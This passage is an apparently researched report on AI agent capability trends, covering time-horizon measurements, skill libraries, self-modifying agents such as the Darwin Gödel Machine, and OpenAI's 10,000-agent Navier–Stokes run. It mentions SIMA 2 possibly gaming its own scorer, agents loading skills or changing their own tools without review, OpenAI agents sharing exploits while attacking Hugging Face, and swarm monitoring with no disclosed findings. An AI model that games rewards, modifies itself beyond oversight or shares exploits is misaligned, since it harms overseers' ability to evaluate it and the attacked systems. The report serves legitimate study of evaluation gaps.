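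The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too low by the same factor, every model's horizon is too low by that factor, and the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would have finished them sooner than the people who did the short tasks would have. The horizons of recent models would then be too low compared with those of older ones, and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and has asked METR for it.

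The choice of tasks makes a bigger difference. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models had not changed. METR has no fixed rule for which tasks belong in the set, so another change of this size in the estimates would not be surprising.

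Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which predicted success better on data held back from the fitting. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose almost in a straight line. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 came from this easier range. This objection does not apply to the growth since then, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have risen exponentially.

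### What a 27-hour horizon does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person would need to do it, not by how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent could also run for a week and achieve very little.

A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do any 27 hours of an employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified. The people it timed were new to the material, so METR compares them with a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knows a company's code might finish in a fraction of the time. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when it was checked automatically.

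Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons of this kind with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies. He uses an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, converted to METR's scale from scores on another index. At the same 80% success rate, this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes.

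This overstates the gap between METR's measurements and real work. METR's latest figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. If the slope were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 5.4 hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam also considers the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of them fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password, no agent can reach 80% at any length. Even so, it would be hard to explain away the whole difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that OpenAI finds its models weaker on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

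Very long tasks raise a different problem, because most of them are collections of shorter ones. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one. It looks for tasks like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that only someone familiar with the earlier work can understand. Cotra points out that such tasks become rare as the length increases. Splitting an hour of debugging among several people doesn't help, but a project that takes one person a month can usually be divided into parts.

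If large projects divide cleanly enough, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written instructions don't capture. Dividing up a six-month project well enough for this to work might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap to run and could keep far more detailed records than any human team would put up with.

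### Tasks that need judgment

METR's update also included tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

However, the models are getting better at such work. METR rated evaluation designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This may be consistent with the finding that none was useful, since a design can be competent without being worth running.

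A benchmark published a month earlier, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), gives a much more favourable picture of the same model. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal sets the problem in advance and tests the other two abilities on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model being tested chooses an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. A run ends after 120 hours, or once the experiments have used 40 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI.

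The multiplier compares how much computing a model and an expert need for their experiments to reach the same score. A model that needs half as much as the expert has a multiplier of 2. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt on each task as the standard. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts' average.

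The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be true if scores improve slowly towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 80 after ten hours and 82 after 20. A model that reaches 82 after ten hours is only two points ahead, but its multiplier is 2 because the expert took twice as long to reach that score. The faster trend is therefore useful for estimating savings in computing, but it is a poor guide to how much better the final results are.

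METR's finding and Sherburn's are compatible because they concern different parts of research. In TasteVal, somebody has already chosen the problem and the score that counts as success. The model has to find good sub-goals, and each experiment shows whether its last sub-goal was a good one. A model asked to design an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, and gets no score that would show it had chosen badly. METR's staff also know which evaluations they lack and which they have already tried, so part of the models' disadvantage may come from missing background.

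*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested AI against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Judging other people's ideas is hard for models too. In *TASTE*, a benchmark unrelated to TasteVal, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimated figure for human researchers was 77%, even though the benchmark kept only pairs on which people had strong and similar views. The right answer is less clear here than in coding, but people still did considerably better than the model.

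Agents can still struggle when the problem is fixed. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real biology laboratories, gave agents everything the laboratory knew at the time, and asked for the next step. Opus 5.5 met 40.5% of the criteria and GPT-6 Astra 40.8%, though the criteria came from what the laboratory actually decided, which may not always have been the best choice. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had not seen what mattered. They also had only one attempt, whereas a model in TasteVal can recover from a poor experiment by running another.

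Training probably explains part of the pattern. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a program is easy to score because it either passes its tests or doesn't, whereas a choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong. This also makes it hard to measure how well agents do on such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

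## Voyager and its successors: agents that store and reuse skills

A time horizon describes what a model can do when METR tests it, but an agent can go on learning after the test. If it stores a method that worked, it may manage a task next month that it fails today, even though the model hasn't changed. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed how this could work in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. Better tools let players dig up better materials, so they progress from wood to stone, iron and finally diamond.

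Voyager ran on GPT-4, whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers gave it one broad goal, to discover as many different things as possible. Voyager chose its own tasks, wrote a program for each and stored the working programs in a library. These programs remained available for any later task, unlike the notes that Astra carried between levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game.

### One skill, from proposal to reuse

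The prompts and code that Wang and colleagues published show how a single skill, such as making a wooden pickaxe, gets into the library.

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the agent's situation, including its inventory, the blocks nearby and the tasks it has completed or failed. It proposes one new task that shouldn't be too hard. For an agent with some wood, this might be making a wooden pickaxe.
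2. GPT-4 writes a short program for the task. It can use basic commands that the researchers wrote, such as mining a block, and the five stored skills that seem most relevant.
3. Voyager runs the program in the game. Error messages and complaints such as a shortage of planks go back to GPT-4, which revises the code.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 checks the result. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent has six planks, four sticks and a crafting table, but no pickaxe. The checker marks the task as failed and explains that a pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks. After four failed attempts, Voyager moves on to another task.
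5. If the check succeeds, the program enters the library as "craftWoodenPickaxe". GPT-3.5 writes a description of it, and software converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
6. Later, Voyager sets itself the task of mining cobblestone and searches the library for descriptions that resemble a rough plan for the task. The new program, "mineCobblestone", first looks for a wooden pickaxe in the inventory and runs "craftWoodenPickaxe" if there isn't one. It then finds some stone and mines eight blocks.

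The larger program joins the library too, so skills build up in layers. For example, if the agent has no furnace, a program for smelting iron makes one from cobblestone. Because each program contains its own sub-goals, GPT-4 no longer has to work them out. In 309 tests, the search ranked the right program first 80% of the time and among the top five 96.5% of the time.

### What the library contributed

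To test the library, the researchers put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds it needed, with successes out of three attempts in brackets. AutoGPT, an earlier agent, failed every attempt without the library.

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
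| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Bucket of lava | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | none (0) |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its skill library and in 11 of 12 without it, so the library's main benefit was cutting the number of rounds by about a third. The library made more difference to AutoGPT, the weaker agent, which went from no successes to four.

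Other parts of the system mattered more for exploration than the skill library. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. Choosing its tasks at random cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the checker cut it by 73%. Without the library, Voyager kept up at first and then levelled off. Reusing skills helps when a task has many parts that the agent has already learned. Voyager made its first stone tool after about nine rounds without the library and 11 with it, but its first iron tool took 29 rounds without the library and 21 with it.

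Minecraft made this easier to try because GPT-4 already knew a lot about the game, and a character that died came back with all its belongings. GPT-4 still sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword. The checker also made mistakes, once failing to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider. If it instead accepted a failed task as complete, a faulty program would enter the library, and later programs could build on it.

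### Skills written by people and by models

Companies now offer something similar for office work and programming. Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, which are folders of instructions and code that also work with other companies' agents. By the spring of 2026, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had counted about two million of these folders, possibly with some duplicates.

Their benchmark tests whether such skills help on 87 tasks in eight fields, and a program checks each result. Agents attempt every task with and without skills written by people. These skills can explain how to do that type of task but must not contain the answer. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. They helped most in natural science (29 percentage points) and least in mathematics (10 points), probably because models already know more of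 the procedures used in mathematics.

For three agents, the researchers also had the model write the skills. One copy of the model studied the task and wrote instructions without solving it, and a fresh copy then attempted the task with those instructions. All three agents did worse than with no skills.

The last row of the table comes from *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used 83 of the tasks and added a method for improving skills through testing.

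| Agent | No skills | Written by the model | Improved by the model through testing | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | | 60.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna in Codex | 45.5% | 42.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

Li and colleagues examined some of the most extreme cases to see why skills the models wrote themselves did harm. Often the agent never opened the skill. In other runs, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task. Some skills also contained errors presented as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent's answer was out by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's organisers later decided to accept millimetres as well, so that example is weaker evidence than it seems.

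The size of the drop is uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, cites an earlier figure from the benchmark, in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the model writes these skills after seeing the task and uses them immediately, so the test doesn't show how well an agent could build a library for tasks it hasn't seen.

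Voyager tested each program before storing it, and Tao and colleagues show that testing makes a large difference here too. In their method, an agent attempts a task with a draft skill, reads the record of what went wrong and writes one or two new versions. A separate reviewer rejects versions that change nothing important or that the agent never opens. The agent can try up to four new versions of each skill.

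The resulting skills outperformed human-written ones overall, though the comparison somewhat favours the agent. It could adjust each skill to its task using automatic scores, whereas people had written theirs independently of the benchmark. Human-written skills were still better in several fields. In cybersecurity, they raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate from 51.4% to 68.6%, while the agent's improved skills left it unchanged. There were only seven cybersecurity tasks, so this result could easily change with a larger set.

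All these agents had a handful of relevant skills to choose from. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the choice harder by mixing in irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000. The skills then helped substantially less, even when the right one was still available. Too many relevant skills can also be a problem. In SkillsBench, agents gained 19 points on tasks with two or three skills, but only 10 on tasks with four or more.

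### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent can also improve its harness. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would be beneficial. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

The system starts with one programming agent that has two simple tools. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Keeping weaker versions helped, because the best agent descended from two that scored worse than their parents.

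Over 80 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model throughout, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file, replace a piece of text instead of the whole file, and have a model choose the best of several attempts. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, success rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during development but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, so some of the apparent improvement was specific to the tasks used to select the agents.

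The changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the original.

The system could not change how it chose agents from the archive. Voyager had a similar limit, since it added skills but never changed how it learned them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems, such as Hyperagents, in which the improvement procedure can also change. Tao and colleagues do this by writing the procedure as a skill, which the agent improves like any other. This raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate from 55.9% to the 60.7% in the table.

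### SIMA 2: learning by changing the weights

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays video games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It is a Gemini model with extra training on gameplay. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes how the agent learned ASKA, a Viking village-building game that was not in its training.

One Gemini model proposes tasks that suit the current situation. SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. Training on the scored attempts changes SIMA 2's weights, and the cycle repeats. The researchers first measured progress on a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them, and after several rounds it passed them all.

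The same scorer supplied the training signal and the final scores, so SIMA 2 could have learned partly to get high scores without doing the tasks better. Better evidence comes from a separate test, in which researchers guided different versions through the game with instructions. A version that had practised on tasks chosen by Gemini got much further than the original, building a shelter within an hour.

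SIMA 2 also applied what it learned in places where it had not practised. After practising in city scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, it scored higher on most test tasks in natural landscapes.

### Stored skills compared with changed weights

A stored skill can be used as soon as its file is copied, but producing a good one can take a while. Voyager made at most four attempts at a task before trying another. Tao and colleagues' method processed about 8.7 million input tokens to improve one skill, and one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks. SIMA 2 needed repeated rounds of play and training.

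Skills stored as files can also move between models, as when AutoGPT used Voyager's library. Training can improve a single model more broadly. SIMA 2 improved in landscapes for which nobody had written instructions, whereas a written skill helps only when its instructions fit the task. Some abilities are also hard to put into words. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Pro succeeded at 7% of the game tasks, despite considerable effort to find good prompts.

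Adding a skill to a library doesn't erase the others, although a crowded library makes the right one harder to find. Training a model's weights to teach it new skills can damage its existing abilities. The SIMA Team mixed general training data with the gameplay, but SIMA 2 still scored lower than the original Gemini model, by a relative 8% in programming, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science. The SIMA Team calls the loss minor, but that seems to understate the drops in mathematics and science.

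The biggest advantage of stored skills is that people can read them. Anyone who knows some programming can see that "mineCobblestone" makes a pickaxe first. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every version of its code, so researchers can trace when a change appeared and restore an earlier version. SIMA 2's weights contain no such record. But Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make code too complicated to understand. Few companies would have time to read thousands of skills.

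### Abilities gained after a test

Tests before release can't cover what an agent learns afterwards. A developer who changes the model's weights can repeat the tests before releasing the new version, but an agent's skill library can change every day on a customer's computer without the developer knowing.

Good evidence shows that skills can change an agent's results a lot while the model's weights stay the same. Human-written skills raised the average success rate on SkillsBench's cybersecurity tasks from 29.5% to 48.4%. On one task, detecting an intrusion in a network, the success rate rose from zero to 81.5%. That task is defensive, but a test of offensive abilities could also give too low a result if the agent had no skills to use.

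Testers can reduce the problem by giving the agent the best harness and skills available. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that did only about as well on SWE-bench as the best open, human-designed agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked. A tester who used the human-designed agent would have had a fair idea of what the model could do. In general, stored skills can't take an agent beyond what its model can carry out.

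GPT-6 Luna solved none of 19 tasks that Tao and colleagues studied when it worked alone or with skills written by people. With skills it had improved through testing, it succeeded 30.5% of the time. A tester who gave the agent only the human-written skills would have concluded that it couldn't do these tasks.

The method needs an automatic way to tell success from failure. Many kinds of work don't provide one, but unfortunately breaking into computers often does, because the agent either gets access or doesn't. Agents can also share what they learn, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did with exploits. The lack of improvement on the seven cybersecurity tasks is only weak evidence against rapid learning in this field.

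None of these experiments compared the results of a developer's safety tests with the same agent's abilities after months of use. They show that the gap could exist, but not how large it usually is. Repeating the tests with the agent's current skill library would measure it directly.

Tao and colleagues recommend that people review skills before putting them into use, partly because an agent may load one without asking its user. Such a review requires a pause between learning a skill and using it, but some agents have no such pause. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

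## The Navier–Stokes proof: 10,000 agents on one problem

Running many copies of a model at once, like storing skills, can get more out of it without retraining. In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they solved it in 88 hours. The problem had been open for about 90 years and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

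### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, and ν is the viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly. The term f is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time, which they call a blowup or singularity. Viscosity works against this by evening out differences in speed.

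OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that a blowup can happen at any positive viscosity. A smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inwards, grows longer and thinner, and speeds up without limit, although its total energy stays finite. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't do this, so Quanta Magazine expects no immediate practical consequences (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

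The official problem requires the outside force to be smooth, which makes a blow-up hard to construct. Anyone can choose a motion u, put it into the equation and calculate the force that would produce it, but if u blows up, that force usually becomes rough or infinite too. For the force to stay smooth, the other terms in the equation have to grow without limit and still cancel almost exactly.

The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed an approach to this. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026), Terence Tao explains that they build the motion in stages, each time adding a finer ripple that makes the motion more extreme but barely changes the force. Their force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, was still too rough to meet the prize's smoothness standard.

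### How OpenAI organised the work

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. On 1 September the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and it set a new, unreleased model to work on all the ones still open.

1. OpenAI's staff divided the agents into groups. Agents could send messages only within their own group. They could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
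2. Different groups received different versions of the problem. The official statement has four. Versions A and B ask for a proof that the motion always stays smooth, and C and D ask for an example in which it breaks down.
3. The agents also tried some easier problems, including the related question for the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and found a blowup with no outside force.
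4. This result convinced the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
5. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.
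6. That group, with about 10,000 agents running at once, reached a solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verify it.

Keeping groups apart means that an agent that wrongly believes it has proved an intermediate result can mislead only its own group. But a good idea also stays in its group until somebody passes it on, which is why the fifth step mattered. OpenAI hasn't tested this arrangement against groups that share everything or agents that work alone. Other researchers have made that comparison with Claude agents on smaller tasks.

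### Messages and tokens per agent

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Dividing by 10,000 gives:

2,700,000 / 10,000 = 270 messages per agent

130,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 13 million tokens per agent

That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so most of what the agents wrote was probably reasoning and code rather than messages.

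These averages don't show how evenly the agents contributed. If a tenth of the agents had sent nine tenths of the messages, those 1,000 agents would have sent 2,430 each and the other 9,000 only 30 each. The decisive idea could also have come from just a few agents.

The division is also rough. The 10,000 agents were those running at the same time in the successful group, but the totals may include groups that failed to solve Navier–Stokes. Many agents probably ran for much less than 88 hours, since some joined only after the Euler result.

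The agents also cannot all have talked to one another individually. A group of 10,000 agents contains about 50 million pairs. If each message went to only one agent, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged a message. The group must have had some structure or shared messages that many agents could read.

According to Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, said the computing cost several million dollars. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

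### Who set the sub-goals

The table lists the main decisions and who made them, as far as OpenAI's account allows.

| Sub-goal or decision | Who set it |
|---|---|
| Work on the open prize problems | People |
| Try every version of Navier–Stokes, in separate groups | People |
| Try easier problems, including Euler | People |
| Concentrate on Navier–Stokes and use the Euler solution | People |
| Try a variety of approaches | People asked for variety; the agents probably chose most of the approaches |
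| Build on insights from other groups | People decided to do this; Codex put the insights together |
| Prove the intermediate results | Probably the agents |

People made most of the large strategic decisions, and the agents apparently did most of the mathematics. According to the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, Bubeck had described the effort as involving "very little human input", a description Buckmaster disputes. It may be fair for the proof itself, but it is misleading for the project, because people decided what to work on and when to change course. The division between human and agent work is less clear for at least one prompt, which OpenAI's staff had Codex write.

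The agents must have set themselves many sub-goals, but the published proof is a poor record of them. The proof starts with an approximate flow and corrects it in stages. This order helps a reader follow the argument, but the agents may have found the parts in a different order, after many failed attempts.

In its announcement, OpenAI did not disclose the agents' messages, the number of groups, or how the successful group divided its work, so it is unclear whether some agents acted as orchestrators. OpenAI also did not say which insights Codex passed on or how many people took part. Without a smaller run for comparison, nobody can tell whether fewer agents, such as 1,000, would have been enough.

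OpenAI reports that it monitored and isolated the agents as it does in its other evaluations, but its announcement includes no findings from the monitoring. The run is good evidence of what a swarm can achieve, but without those findings, readers can learn little about whether any agents adopted sub-goals that OpenAI would have forbidden.

### The dispute over credit

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort concerned Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic. They had spent about a year working privately on related problems, using several models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. By Buckmaster's account, they found a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force on 15 August. They published it on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else using the smooth-force route, and he got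 no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. He also alleges that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", and TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* adds that he apologised for one remark. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and it recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but it considers this unlikely and says the two sides' proofs differ significantly.

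The public evidence is inconclusive. Versions C and D of the official problem allow an outside force, so an effort that covered every version would have tried using one anyway. The agents could also have learned the method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's public papers. But OpenAI began only after hearing the rumour, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

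On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This is a stronger result because the fluid breaks down through its own motion. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines how they used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. With Matei Coiculescu they also proved blowup for the Euler equations without a force, which OpenAI's agents had done in September. AI contributed heavily to both proofs, and both have Lean versions.

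### Why a checkable proof suits a large group

A proof that a computer can check is well suited to a large group of unreliable agents, because only one of them has to be right. Suppose each of 10,000 agents independently has one chance in 2,000 of finding a correct proof. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

On average, five of the 10,000 agents will find a correct proof. If one in 100 of the others produces a wrong proof that looks convincing, there will be about 100 of those, and someone who picks a convincing proof at random will be wrong about 95% of the time. Lean rejects all the wrong proofs. The voting method that solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi wouldn't work here, because only a tiny minority of the agents would have the right answer.

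Copies of one model that read each other's messages may also share a blind spot, in which case adding more copies helps much less than the formula predicts. Giving the groups different versions of the problem and encouraging different approaches should reduce this risk.

Checking a proof also takes less work than searching for one. The website codekk has a copy of OpenAI's instructions, which give two commands for rebuilding the Lean proofs. However, OpenAI mentions using Lean only after the agents had found their solution. During the search, the agents had to decide which unfinished arguments were worth pursuing, and OpenAI hasn't explained how they did so.

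Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. According to Quanta Magazine, people still have to check that it matches the original problem, though this is much less work than checking a proof of more than 100 pages. The written proof can also differ from the Lean proof, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) finds that OpenAI's two proofs do not correspond. The Lean proof is still valid, but it doesn't verify every step of a written argument that differs from it.

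A correct proof may also teach people very little. Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians had learned little from OpenAI's proof. Tao regards solving such problems as only a stand-in for the real aim of understanding. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof of his own Euler result the most horrendous he had ever read, and he and Alpöge were still trying to make it readable when they published. With a reliable checker, a swarm can produce results that people have good reason to trust long before anyone understands them.

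### Cursor's planners and workers

The programming-tool company Cursor had already tried another division of labour. In January 2026 it ran hundreds of agents at once on a single software project, as Wilson Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The agents wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens.

Cursor first treated the agents as equals that coordinated through a shared file. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises Lin's account, this failed because locks, which let only one agent at a time change something, created bottlenecks, and because the agents became risk-averse. An agent can easily leave a difficult part to the others if it isn't in charge of that part.

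Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can hand part of the planning to sub-planners. Workers carry out the tasks without coordinating with one another or considering the whole project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether the project is finished.

The agents used this arrangement to build a web browser from scratch in about a week. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works". In another project, the agents spent three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one programming framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. Cursor later wrote in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* that the models had failed in predictable ways on long tasks and that it had built a custom harness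 to deal with this.

Cursor's agents set more of the large sub-goals than OpenAI's did. At Cursor, people chose the project, and the planner agents decided which parts it needed and in what order. OpenAI's staff stepped in halfway through to move agents and pass on ideas.

Mistakes also have different effects in the two kinds of task. In a search for a proof, 9,999 agents can fail without spoiling the result, as long as one succeeds and somebody recognises it. A browser needs thousands of parts that work together, so a worker's mistake stays in the product unless another agent finds and repairs it. Cursor's judge is a language model, and nobody has an exact definition of a finished browser for it to apply. Moving existing code to a new framework is easier to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

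## Claude agents asked to cooperate: shared work, copied mistakes and trust

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude agents looking for security flaws in software did better together than separately. OpenAI didn't make that comparison for its 10,000 agents, which worked on a larger job. Anthropic also tested whether groups of Claude agents could build something together and whether they trusted the right sources.

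### Searching for flaws together and apart

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, asking them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. The usual method, which Anthropic uses for its own scans of open-source software, is to give each agent a piece of code to search alone.

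With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Per million tokens, this comes to:

266 / 27 ≈ 9.9 flaws for the coordinating agents

21 / 6.5 ≈ 3.2 flaws for the independent agents

The coordinating agents therefore look three times as efficient, but the two groups searched different code. The independent agents had instructions to search each project's core directories, while the coordinating agents could search anywhere, and about half the flaws they found were outside the core. If we count only flaws in the core, the coordinating agents' rate falls to about 133 / 27 ≈ 4.9.

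Anthropic calls this comparable with the independent agents' rate. The coordinating agents are ahead by a factor of about 1.5, but that is a small difference between two single runs, especially since "about half" is a rough figure. The calculation also includes all the tokens the coordinating agents spent outside the core, which lowers their rate. Most of their apparent advantage came from the freedom to choose where to search. Independent agents might have gained from the same freedom, although without a forum many of them might have chosen the same places.

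The two groups had only 12 flaws in common. The coordinating agents had therefore missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. This gives a rough idea of how many flaws remained. If the coordinating agents had the same chance (12 in 21, or 57%) of finding any flaw in the core, the total number there would be:

133 / (12/21) ≈ 233

Together the two groups found 133 + 21 − 12 = 142 of these, which leaves about 90 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because copies of one model tend to find the same flaws, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance. Someone trying to fix the software would benefit from using both methods.

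The coordinating agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this approach to beat uncoordinated searching in future. Anderson thinks cooperation already matters more in real attacks than it did here. Several agents can act before the defenders respond, and one agent can tell another what kind of flaw to look for. Anderson's view seems likely to be right, since an agent can find a flaw in a single piece of code without help, but a break-in often requires using several flaws in the right order.

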